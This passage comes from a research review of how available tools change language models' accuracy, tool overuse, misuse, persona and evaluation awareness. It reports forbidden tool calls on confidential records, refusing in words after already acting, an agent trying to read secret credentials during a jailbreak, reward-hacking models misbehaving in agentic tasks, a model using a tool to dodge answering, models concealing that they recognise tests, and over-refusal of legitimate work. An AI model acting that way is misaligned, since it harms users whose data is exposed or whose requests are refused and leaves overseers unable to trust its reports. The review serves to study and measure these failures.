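| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | 65.2% |
| All six | 98.2% | 63.5% | 24.6% | 69.5% |

### Failures without a call

Flash-Lite's result is the best evidence so far that a tool can change a model's reply without being called. With the tool available, Flash-Lite got 383 of the 500 questions wrong and called the tool on only 39, so it failed at least 344 questions without calling it. It had missed only three questions when it had no tool, so it would probably have failed very few of those 344 anyway. The studies of harmful requests couldn't rule out that the model would have failed the same requests without a tool.

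By the same arithmetic, Gemini 2.5 Flash had at least 106 failures without a call, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had at least 42. Both counts are still far higher than with no tool available, when Flash missed two questions and Pro missed one. For Pro, though, calls could account for up to three quarters of the failures.

Llama 3.3 70B's 57-point fall is weak evidence about the effect of an unused tool, because much of the model's trouble evidently began after it called the tool. It called the tool on 380 questions and got 310 wrong overall, so at least 190 of its failures followed a call. On the questions that needed the tool, it called the tool every time but gave a correct final answer only 35% of the time.

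GPT-OSS and Grok barely changed, so adding a tool definition doesn't always make a model lose answers. Model size doesn't predict the loss, since GPT-OSS is small and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Geminis, lost a third of its answers. Flash-Lite would still have scored 92% on a test that checked only for unneeded tool calls.

Adding these definitions caused the failures, but we don't know which feature of them was responsible, because the experiment did not test neutral text of the same length or a tool from an unrelated domain.

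### After an earlier tool call

Asking a question that needed a tool earlier in the conversation helped the two models that had lost the most answers when tools were enabled. Llama again answered 165 of the questions that it had answered without tools but missed with them enabled. It also missed 31 that it had answered in both conditions. For Flash-Lite, the counts were 99 and 21.

Paturi and colleagues conclude that the earlier call hurt the performance of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, but their results give little support for this. Flash regained 64 questions and lost 81 others, while Pro regained 74 and lost 86. By McNemar's test, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 16% of the time for Flash and 34% for Pro. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so some of these changes are probably variation between runs.

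### Does the model treat the tool as a limit?

Paturi and colleagues think that some models treat a narrow tool as a limit on what they may answer. The anemometer reply fits this explanation well. The researchers also point out that the worst results tend to come in domains where the tool's function is closest to the question. The median model solved only 37% of indefinite integrals when it had a tool for definite ones.

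The pattern isn't consistent across domains. The measurement domain had the highest median, at 91%, even though its unit-conversion tool could answer one of the questions, how many metres are in a kilometre.

The researchers also repeated the experiment with four sentences added to the system prompt. These told the model that tools are optional and that having them "does not limit your general knowledge or the kinds of questions you may answer". They also told it to use a tool only when a question specifically requires one, and otherwise to answer directly rather than refuse.

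| Model | Tool not needed, correct: before | After | Tool needed, correct: before | After | Tool needed, called: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.4% | 64.4% | 78.8% | 95.8% | 85.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.4% | 93.8% | 98.6% | 94.0% | 99.2% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.6% | 93.4% | 95.4% | 86.8% | 98.2% | 98.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 94.6% | 95.2% | 84.6% | 79.8% | 94.4% | 72.4% |
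| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100.0% | 97.6% | 86.0% | 85.4% | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.0% | 83.6% | 35.0% | 87.2% | 100.0% | 99.6% |

On questions that need no tool, the average rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the drop caused by enabling the tools. Llama gained the most, at 45.6 points. Flash-Lite gained 41 points but still failed more than a third of the questions.

A developer can apply this fix in a minute, but it makes some models worse on questions that need the tool. GPT-OSS had almost nothing to gain from it and stopped calling the tool on about a fifth of those questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the tool as often as before, but its answers to those questions also got worse.

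The instruction is weaker as a test of the explanation. It corrects the supposed misreading, but it also tells the model to answer directly, which could raise the score whatever caused the failures. Llama's results suggest that the instruction does more than clarify the tool's scope. On questions that needed the tool, Llama called it just as often as before, but its share of correct answers rose from 35.0% to 87.2%. Testing each of the instruction's four sentences separately would show which matter.

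Paturi and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Their absence hardly matters for Flash-Lite's 76-point fall, which has a margin of error of about 4 points, but it matters more for differences of a few points, especially because four domains contain repeated questions. The judge belongs to the same family as three of the models, although it only had to check simple facts. The more serious limits are that each domain had a single tool, while real products often have dozens, and that all six models are now at least a generation old.

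### What unneeded tools cost

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models and measures how often they use tools they don't need. Sixteen models attempted the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Each model tried every problem eight times without tools and eight times with a Python interpreter available. A problem counted as easy for a model if it answered correctly at least half the time without the tool.

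The table shows five of the models. The last two columns combine the results on easy and hard problems, weighted by the number of each.

| Model | Easy problems, no tool | Easy problems, with tool | Calls per easy problem | All problems, no tool | All problems, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 | 95.3% | 91.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 | 89.2% | 87.2% |
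| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 | 85.2% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 99.2% | 97.6% | 0.56 | 96.1% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.0% | 64.2% | 1.00 | 84.6% | 59.3% |

Part of the drop in accuracy on easy problems comes from how those problems were selected. A problem was more likely to count as easy if a model happened to get it right without the tool, so accuracy would probably have dropped somewhat on any second attempt. Accuracy across all problems isn't affected by this selection, and it still drops in all five models.

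GPT-5.2 made only one call for every ten easy problems, yet its accuracy fell by 4.3 points. If calls caused the whole drop, they would have had to turn a right answer into a wrong one in more than 40% of the runs that included a call. That seems high for grade-school math, so the tool's presence may have caused some of the drop by itself. But the evidence is much weaker than for Flash-Lite, and the drop is much smaller.

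Some of the other figures look doubtful. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved only about 36% of the problems without tools, which suggests a fault in the prompting or scoring. Qwen3 8B made 0.56 calls per easy problem in this test but 2.2 per well-known problem in another test from the same paper.

Zeng and colleagues offer two reasons for needless calls. One is that models judge their own knowledge badly. When the researchers sorted problems by how often a model solved them in 1,024 attempts without tools, calls didn't become rarer as the model became more reliable. The other is training that rewards only a correct final answer. In their analysis, a call is worthwhile if

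P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ / R) × (extra cost of the call)

R is the reward for a correct answer, and λ is the weight that training gives to cost. If λ is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and the best policy is to call a tool whenever it improves the odds of a correct answer at all. In one training run, a 7B model's calls rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per problem. Subtracting a small penalty for each call reduced a 7B model's calls by two thirds and its accuracy by about 1 point. These results support the account of training, but that account can't explain why a model would make calls that lower its accuracy. Such a model must also overestimate the tool or underestimate its own ability.

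*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy models lose at each stage of tool use. It tested three models on GSM8K problems with irrelevant but plausible details added. Qwen3 32B solved 91.4% by ordinary reasoning, 78.6% when it had to write in the format of tool calls but had no tools, and 50.9% when it could call a tool that did nothing. A working calculator raised this only to 75.8%. The first drop, which came before any tool result, was 12.8 points for Qwen3 32B but only 0.6 for Qwen3 4B and 4.0 for GPT-4.1 mini. On factual questions, all the losses were much smaller for the two larger models.

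A tool that always returned "no information" also lowered accuracy in some tests by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*. On math problems, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 56% to 20%, while Gemma 3 12B's fell by only a point. On questions about tables, Gemma's fell from 71% to 29%. The paper's main finding is that the wording of a question can determine whether a model calls a tool. Qwen3 8B used an atom-counting tool for four wordings of one question, but for the fifth it counted in prose and got the answer wrong. An experiment that words each question only one way, as Paturi and colleagues' did, might give somewhat different figures with other wordings.

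A model with search tools can also make an unneeded call instead of saying "I don't know". *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) reports that search generally made answers more accurate when a question had an answer, but made models worse at declining to answer questions that had none. This problem grew over the course of a conversation.

### Calling a tool because the request fits it

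A model may also call a tool that obviously can't help. *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store. The only available tool checks Nintendo Switch games, but the model calls it because the request supplies the game title and region that the tool takes as inputs.

Structural alignment bias is the researchers' term for this tendency to call a tool because the details of a request fit its arguments. They built 5,050 pairs in which a request fitted a tool's arguments but not its purpose, and tested five open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models called the wrong tool in 10.5% to 41.9% of cases, and in as many as 90.4% when the tool had four more arguments that the request could fill. With randomly chosen tools, which most earlier tests used, the rate never exceeded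 0.2%.

Further tests support the idea that the fit between the request and the tool's arguments is responsible. Replacing an argument with one the request couldn't fill cut wrong calls by 58% in Qwen3 8B and by 83% in another model, Watt-Tool. Moving details from the arguments into the tool's description made the text resemble the request more closely, but the models made fewer calls, so similar wording alone doesn't explain the effect.

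These models ignored a tool's subject, which is almost the reverse of Flash-Lite's mistake of treating it as a boundary. The requests differ too, because Liu and colleagues' questions mostly ask for information a model would have to look up, so the right reply is usually to admit that no suitable tool is available. Still, the same bias might explain some of Llama 3.3 70B's needless calls. "What is the capital of Australia?" contains a place name, which a tool for looking up places presumably takes as an argument.

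Telling the models to point out when no tool was suitable helped the three Qwen3 models but made almost no difference to the other two. Adjusting the models' attention heads worked better. The researchers strengthened connections that seemed to check a tool's purpose and weakened others that matched details to arguments. On requests with one added argument, Qwen3 8B's wrong calls fell from 51.6% to 6.5%. Its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 71 to 67 with single calls but rose from 62 to 66 with several.

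It isn't clear whether reasoning before the reply helps. Liu and colleagues found that it lowered Qwen3 8B's wrong calls from 47.2% to 30.8% on a small sample. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that it raised the same model's error rate with an irrelevant tool from 36.2% to 56.8%. The second test also counted invented tools, and its requests didn't necessarily fit the irrelevant tool's arguments. Reasoning could plausibly make a model both better at noticing a mismatch and more inclined to make up a tool that would solve the problem.

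### Recognizing that no tool is needed

If a model calls a calculator to add 20 and 20, either its activations don't reflect that the problem is easy, or they do and it calls the calculator anyway. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*. They counted a question as needing no tool for a given model if that model answered it correctly in all ten attempts without one. They then made a calculator available for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

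| Model | Arithmetic: needless calls | Arithmetic: missed calls | Factual: needless calls | Factual: missed calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 38.2% | 3.5% | 13.2% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 12.0% | 14.5% | 23.1% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.4% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.0% | 39.0% | 12.7% | 20.1% |

Small models can call tools too rarely as well as too often. Qwen3 8B overused the calculator, while both Llama models more often failed to use it when they needed it. However, a problem counts as needing a tool even if the model solves it nine times out of ten without one, so some of the missed calls would have helped little.

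Cheng and colleagues next trained probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a model's activations. One probe predicted whether the model needed a tool and another whether it would call one. Both worked fairly well on arithmetic, but the first was weaker on factual questions. In the two models they traced in detail, most errors occurred when the first probe was right but the model's action didn't match it. Using the first probe to force or block calls cut Qwen3 8B's errors on new arithmetic problems from 41.6% to 9.4%.

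*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar conclusion from tests of six models on 2,250 single-step tasks. By default, Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, which fits its behavior in Paturi and colleagues' experiment. A probe still identified which tasks needed a tool, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96.

That paper's title overstates the evidence. A probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. The information may also be fairly superficial, because the hard tasks had features such as numbers in the trillions or invented place names. But the probes still worked on the medium-difficulty tasks alone, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.91, so they were detecting more than the difference between easy and hard.

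Instructions were a poor way to close the gap. Telling models to use tools "only if necessary" changed almost nothing. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls by 0.46 per task but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points, with the greatest loss on hard tasks, where the models needed the tools. Sun and colleagues did better by using the probe to choose the first sentence of the reply, either "I can solve this directly without using a tool" or a statement that the model needed one. This reduced calls by 0.48 per task and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points.

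Blocking needless tool calls would have helped Flash-Lite little, because it made few of them and still failed to answer. An opening sentence that commits the model to solving the problem might help more, but Sun and colleagues tested it only as a way to control tool calls.

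## Instructions supplied with tools, and effects on persona

When Paturi and colleagues enabled irrelevant tools, four extra sentences in the system prompt recovered most of the answers the models had lost. There is good evidence that the wording of instructions can also affect whether a model uses a tool to do harm. Much less is known about whether tools change a model's tone, how it describes itself or the values it expresses.

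### Three system prompts for the same tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models in simulated organizations such as a school, a law firm and a drug trial. Each model had four or five tools, and users tried to get it to open or misuse confidential records. Some users asked directly, while others invented an emergency or claimed to be a senior official. Every run had tools enabled, so the benchmark measures the effect of instructions, not of tool availability. Gupta and colleagues, who adapted the benchmark, mistakenly describe it as comparing plain chat with tool use.

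The system prompt came in three versions. The neutral one described the job and asked the model to use the available tools to help with the user's request. The safety version also told it to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and to explain a refusal rather than go ahead. The encouraging version instead added that it should always call the relevant tools first and use as many as it could.

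There were 17,420 usable runs, of which 13,533 were attempts at misuse. A program flagged every forbidden call, even if other software then blocked it. The table gives the share of misuse attempts in which the model made no forbidden call:

| Model | Safety prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 80% | 74% | 21 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 31% | 16% | 57 points |
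| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57% | 33% | 24% | 33 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38% | 21% | 50% | 29 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64% | 30% | 25% | 39 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 60% | 23% | 15% | 45 points |

A few sentences in the prompt shifted these rates by 21 to 57 percentage points, with no change to the tools. Even the neutral prompt asks for tool use, so the experiment can't show what the models would have done if given tool definitions but no instructions about using them.

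The wording of the user's request mattered less. Half of the requests named a tool or dataset, and half described only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, at 10 points. This is mildly reassuring about studies that mention tools in only one condition, but Cartagena and Teixeira compared the two wordings only with tools enabled.

### Calling fewer tools

The prompts affected forbidden calls mostly by changing whether the model called any tools. GPT-5.2 made no calls in 67% of runs with the safety prompt, 22% with the neutral prompt and 2% with the encouraging one. When it did call a tool, it avoided forbidden calls only 15%, 11% and 14% of the time, respectively, so the prompts hardly affected which actions it chose.

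Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead similarly comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgment. With the neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of runs. In the remaining runs, it avoided forbidden calls 24% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for the other models.

That seems too harsh. In most of the simulated organizations, any call to a tool that retrieved data counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right response. To tell good judgment from excessive caution, we would need to know whether Claude still used its tools for legitimate work. The benchmark includes 3,887 runs with legitimate requests, but the paper reports only how often models made forbidden calls in them, not how often they completed the task.

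The encouraging prompt did increase forbidden calls on the legitimate requests, from 1.8% of runs with the neutral prompt to 7.7%. In one case, a user asked DeepSeek to check a single setting. After finding it, DeepSeek made a second call for the entire configuration.

When users attempted misuse, encouraging DeepSeek to use its tools also unexpectedly reduced its average number of calls from 3.4 to 1.8 and raised the share of runs with no calls from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira have no explanation for this. Developers therefore can't assume that telling a model to use its tools will always increase tool use.

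### Refusing in words after acting

The benchmark is named after a gap between words and actions. A run counts as a gap if the model's final reply is a refusal with no personal data in it, but the model has made at least one forbidden call. With the encouraging prompt, this happened in 28% of GPT-5.2's runs. The other models stayed below 10% with every prompt.

The gap looks larger as a share of refusals. With the encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in words 266 times, and in 211 of those runs (79%) it had made a forbidden tool call. For Claude, the share was 7%. The safety prompt reduced these cases, but 219 remained across the six models.

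Cartagena and Teixeira describe the refusal and the forbidden call as simultaneous, but their scoring rule doesn't require that. The program scores the first reply after all the tool calls have finished, so a model could open a patient's record, read it and then decline to pass it on. That is still a breach, since the model wasn't allowed to open the record, but it is partly a late refusal rather than a contradiction. The tool result itself could also have prompted the refusal.

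A low gap rate also does not mean that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in words has a gap rate of zero no matter how many records it hands over.

In one run with the encouraging prompt, a user told Claude to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security rules. In its written reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and decided not to help bypass security. It then tried to read four secret credentials, reasoning that the tools had their own access controls. The tools did have access controls in this run, and the software blocked the calls.

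The system prompt may have encouraged that reasoning. All three versions told the model that if a tool call was denied, it should read the reason and adjust its approach, which implies that something else is checking its calls. Testing a version without that line would show whether the line made models less careful.

### The same comparison in open models

Gupta and colleagues also used neutral, safety and tool-encouraging prompts with their five open models. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call with tools:

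| Model | Safety prompt | Neutral prompt | Encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 39% | 63% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 25% | 49% |
| Command R 7B | 4% | 8% | 18% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3% | 25% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11% | 37% | 25% |

The safety prompt narrowed the gap between chat and tool use in every model but did not close it in any. Each prompt had 128 harmful requests, and these figures count only the ones refused in chat. For Mistral and Command R, the improvement was only a few requests and could easily be chance. The falls of more than 20 points in the other three models are much harder to attribute to chance.

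Encouragement roughly doubled the rate in Mistral and Command R. In the other three models, the rate was lower with encouragement than with the neutral prompt, though not by enough to rule out chance. These results and the DeepSeek result make it hard to predict how an instruction to use tools will affect a particular model. Adding a safety instruction reduced forbidden or unsafe calls in all 11 models across the two studies, but neither study shows how much legitimate work it also prevented.

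Much smaller changes in wording can affect whether a model calls a tool for a harmless task. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski wrote three descriptions of the same tool for questions about graphs (networks of points and lines). Microsoft's Phi-4 called the tool in 45% of runs with one description, 92% with another and 77% with the third. On questions about molecules, moving the description into the system message made Qwen3 8B call the tool every time, however the question was worded.

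The most extreme result came from instructions about how to format the answer. Qwen2.5 72B's call rate differed by 99 percentage points between wordings of the graph questions that ended with different formatting instructions. When the researchers ended all the wordings with the same sentence, this difference disappeared, but Qwen3 8B's range on graph questions grew from 10 points to 21.

### Tone, flattery and self-description

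No published experiment appears to have compared a model's tone, flattery, self-description or stated values with tools on and off, using the same prompt each time and one that needs no tools. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Paturi and colleagues already have replies that could be scored for self-description, but they scored only correctness, so we don't know how many of Flash-Lite's failures included a false statement about what it could do.

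*TEA-Bench* (2026) provides indirect evidence about tone by comparing how well models support people in distress with and without tools. For users who wanted practical help, tools raised every model's overall score, and several models made far fewer false statements. For users who mainly wanted emotional support, some models became less empathetic with tools. The paper suggests that they pushed tool-related advice instead of adapting to what the user said. But the models used the tools, so the change in tone could have come from the results, such as a list of nearby clinics, rather than from enabling the tools.

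*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) compares flattery in chat apps and APIs. Klem and Peters took posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and sent the same posts to four companies' models through both the API and the consumer app.

One test used 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, and measured how often the model softened its criticism. Another presented 1,000 conflicts twice, once from each side, and measured how often the model told both people they weren't to blame.

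| Model | Softened criticism: API | App | Sided with both people: API | App |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.4% | 60.6% | 11.1% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.1% | 64.3% | 22.1% | 38.3% |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 74.8% | 92.3% | 20.4% | 44.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.3% | 45.9% | 82.3% | 43.0% |

The results on siding with both people are more reliable, because the model had to give a fixed verdict and no judge was needed. GPT-4o judged whether criticism was softened. Among replies on which two human raters agreed, the raters found softened criticism in 20% and GPT-4o found it in 39%. This casts doubt on the exact percentages, though probably not on a difference as large as Claude's.

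Most of these apps flattered users more than the API did, but tools are only one of many possible reasons. Apps also add safety systems, memory and instructions about conversational style, and may send a message to a different version of the model. Klem and Peters say their design can't identify which feature was responsible. DeepSeek showed the opposite pattern, siding with both people far less often in its app. Klem and Peters also cite an earlier study in which GPT-4o gave more overt praise through the API than in ChatGPT, while GPT-5 showed almost no difference.

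Sending the same posts through the API with and without an app's tool definitions would show whether tools contribute. The verdict test would be especially useful here because it needs no tool and leaves little room for differences in style.

A model's apparent values can also differ between chat and agentic tasks. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways. After safety training with chat-style prompts, it behaved well in chat-style tests but continued to misbehave in agentic tasks. However, the agentic tasks differed from the chats in much more than the presence of tools, and the researchers had deliberately taught the model about ways to cheat, so the result is weak evidence of how a tool definition would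 affect an ordinary model's values.

### A tool for leaving the conversation

Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, used a tool to study what models prefer. They gave models three ways to leave a conversation:

- **A tool.** Its description told the model that it could call the tool if it would prefer to switch to a new interaction.
- **A text string.** The system prompt made almost the same offer, but the model had to write a particular word.
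- **A prompt.** After a reply, an inserted message asked the model whether it wanted to continue or leave.

When three open models continued real conversations between people and chatbots, they left 0.28% to 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and method. The researchers think these rates are overestimates. The earlier replies in each conversation came from a different chatbot, which may have raised the rates as much as fourfold. When the researchers inserted a prompt asking about leaving, about 22% of one model's exits were mistakes. For example, a model that had been translating text might treat the prompt as more text to translate. After adjusting for both problems, the researchers estimate a range of 0.06% to 7%.

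The comparison between the tool and the text string is the most relevant here because the offer is nearly the same in both, but only the first includes a tool definition. Ensign and colleagues found that changing the method affected both how many conversations a model left and which ones, while rewording the offer mostly affected only how many. When they moved the inserted prompt's text into the system prompt, the pattern of exits changed again and matched none of the three original methods. A model's apparent preference to leave therefore depends heavily on how and where it receives the option.

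Some jailbreaks made two Qwen models refuse less often but use the exit tool more often. The researchers estimate that the models exited without refusing in up to 34% of cases with a jailbreak, compared with at most 2% without one. A test without an exit tool would have recorded only the drop in refusals.

The 34% is an estimate because the researchers never measured refusals and exits in the same run when they used the tool or the text string. A model that leaves may write nothing else, so there may be no reply to score. They measured refusals separately, with no exit option present, and multiplied the probability of not refusing each prompt by the probability of leaving. This assumes that refusing and leaving are independent for any given prompt, and that the option to leave doesn't change how often a model refuses.

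Nobody has tested the second assumption. The paper's appendix warns that an exit tool could have unexpected effects, such as making a model steer the conversation toward an end because it thinks it is supposed to leave. It also lists the effect of an exit option on unrelated tasks as an open question. The answer matters in practice because some Claude models have an exit tool.

Ensign and colleagues tried to control for the presence of a tool by giving Qwen2.5 7B one that only generated a random word, but the model used it to avoid answering. Its reasoning in one case was that calling the tool "would allow me to sidestep the issue". Even a useless tool may therefore not be a neutral control.

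### Do tools make a model think it is being tested?

A list of tools might change a model's behavior by leading it to infer that it is working as an agent, whose job is to complete tasks. The evidence on refusals gives this idea limited support. In the KU Leuven experiment, a system prompt describing the model as an autonomous agent had little effect until the tools were visible. If the role matters, describing it isn't enough to produce the effect.

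Another possibility is that the model suspects it is being tested, since safety researchers often supply invented tools. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from real use, might behave better when it thinks it is being tested.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The paper cites an earlier study by Needham and colleagues that reported up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents.

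Agent tests and real agent sessions both involve tools, so the figure for agents doesn't show that models recognize tests by the presence of tools. A model that tells the two apart must be relying on something else, such as an artificial task or implausible data.

In the collection that Li and colleagues used, about 60% of the agent transcripts came from real use, compared with 37% of the chat transcripts. A model that labeled every agent transcript "real" and every chat "test" would reach an AUROC of about 0.60 from this difference alone. The difference results from how the researchers assembled the collection, and other collections could have the opposite bias.

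Models can also mention tests without being asked. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, measured how often Qwen3.5 27B's reasoning suggested that someone was testing it:

| Source of the prompts | Tools involved | Reasoning that mentions being tested |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, harmful requests in chat | no | 14.0% |
| AgentHarm, harmful tasks for agents | yes | 0.5% |
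| Agentic Misalignment, scenarios that tempt an agent to misbehave | yes | 13.5% |
| WildChat, real conversations | no | 9.5% |

The two agent tests gave very different results, and the model mentioned testing more often in real conversations than on AgentHarm. Tools therefore don't always make it say it suspects a test. But the prompts differ in so many ways that the comparison can't show whether tools make such remarks more or less common.

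*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) also found little suspicion among agents with simulated tools. A search of two models' reasoning found explicit references to a test, benchmark or experiment in none of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 35,095 passages and 37 of MiMo V2.5's 44,240. Remarks that tool results looked simulated appeared in 0.01% and 0.31% of passages, respectively. The researchers had removed some obvious clues from the prompts. Every run had tools, so there is no baseline without them.

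A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so its silence is only weak evidence that it didn't notice. Donnelly and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute finding about two versions of Claude. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests and Opus 4.5 identified 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

Models may be especially unlikely to reveal that they recognize a test when they are working as agents. Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen to print a special symbol in its reply whenever it recognized a test. When the system prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, this model printed the symbol on 94.3% of HarmBench requests but only 6.3% of AgentHarm tasks. The model was told about the evaluation in both cases, so the low rate on agent tasks can't be explained simply by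 a lack of reason to suspect a test. Perhaps the model disregarded the statement once it had a task to carry out, or wrote too little ordinary text around its tool calls for the symbol to appear.

Researchers could separate the effect of tools from that of the prompts by rerunning the HarmBench requests with an unused tool in the input, then asking the model whether it had been tested.

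## How AI companies and government evaluators test tool configurations

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test it both as a chatbot and as an agent. Comparing the two sets of results doesn't isolate the effect of a tool that is available but unused, because the tests differ in their requests, instructions and scoring as well as their tools. The companies designed these tests for other purposes, but they could measure that effect with much the same setup.

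Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes the conditions of each test closely enough to show this. The two names refer to one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has fewer and is for vetted users. Anthropic ran four kinds of safety test on it:

- Refusal tests in chat check whether the model declines harmful requests and answers harmless ones.
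- Misuse tests give the model tools and a user who wants it to do something harmful with them.
- Prompt-injection tests give an agent a harmless task, but an attacker has hidden instructions in something it will read, such as an email.
- Capability tests measure how well the model could carry out a dangerous task if it tried.

The table gives the configuration for the main tests. "Not stated" means that Anthropic's description of the test leaves the point open.

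| Test | Tools enabled | System prompt | Same requests with only the tools removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests, API | presumably none | none | not applicable |
| The same requests, Claude app | not stated | near-final version of the app's own | none reported |
| Malicious coding requests | standard Claude Code tools | Claude Code's own | none reported |
| Malicious computer use | tools for a graphical interface and a command line | not stated | none reported |
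| Influence campaigns (capability) | account creation, posting, audience figures and others | not stated | none reported |
| Prompt injection, outside benchmark | coding, general tools or a graphical interface, depending on the scenario | not stated | none reported |

The first row includes "presumably" because Anthropic doesn't mention tools for that test. But its API automatically adds a system prompt to any request with tools, so a test without a system prompt should have had no tools.

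It is harder to tell which system prompt, if any, the model received in the computer-use test. Anthropic introduces its misuse tests with a note that "Mythos 5.1" refers to results on the API without a system prompt. But it also uses that name for the Claude Code results, which came from tests with Claude Code's system prompt, so the name alone doesn't show that a test was run without one.

### The Claude app and the bare model

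Anthropic comes closest to comparing configurations in its chat tests. It sent the same requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, to the bare model through the API and to the model with the Claude app's system prompt.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: API | Claude app | Harmless requests refused: API | Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
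| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

In the app, Fable 5.1's failure rate on harmful requests fell from 5.33% to 0.47%, but it also refused roughly one more of every 300 harmless requests.

The configuration also changed which model looked safest. Fable 5.1 had the worst score of the four on the API but was practically tied for the best in the app, where Opus 5 came last. In both settings, the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 was larger than the reported margins of error. A customer who used the API results to choose between them would have picked the one that did worse in the app.

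Anthropic credits the improvement to the safety instructions in the app's prompt, and they very probably account for most of it. But the Claude app normally has tools too, and the list Simon Willison obtained includes 23. If Anthropic ran the test with the app's usual features on, the model received those tools' definitions along with the safety instructions. If it only copied the system prompt into ordinary API requests, the model may have received none. It's unclear from the published figures whether tools added to the improvement, reduced it or had no effect.

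The difference was larger in long conversations, where another Claude model played a user who gradually pushed toward harm. On suicide and self-harm, Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout the conversation in 60% of cases on the API and 94% in the app. On child safety, the rate was 84% on the API and 100% in the app. On elections, it was 90% on the API and 88% in the app, a difference within the margin of error.

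Anthropic also changed the prompt because its testers found that Fable 5.1 tended to validate self-harm as a way of coping. Its responses acknowledged that self-harm can bring relief, even while discouraging the user from doing it. Before launch, Anthropic added instructions that steer Claude away from describing self-harm as effective, even if the user does so first. Anthropic reports that this partly corrected the problem.

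The corrective instructions apply only in the app. A developer who builds a counseling service on the API gets the model without them, and Anthropic encourages such developers to add comparable safeguards. These developers would benefit from knowing whether adding a few tools makes the underlying problem better or worse, but the tests in chat weren't designed to measure that.

### Misuse tests with tools

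For the coding test, Anthropic gave its models the standard Claude Code tools and 122 requests about cybersecurity. Half were malicious, such as writing malware or code to flood a website with traffic. The other half were sensitive but permitted, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request ten times. The computer-use test had 112 harmful tasks, including surveillance and the large-scale abuse of online services.

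| Model | Malicious coding requests refused | Permitted security requests completed | Malicious computer tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
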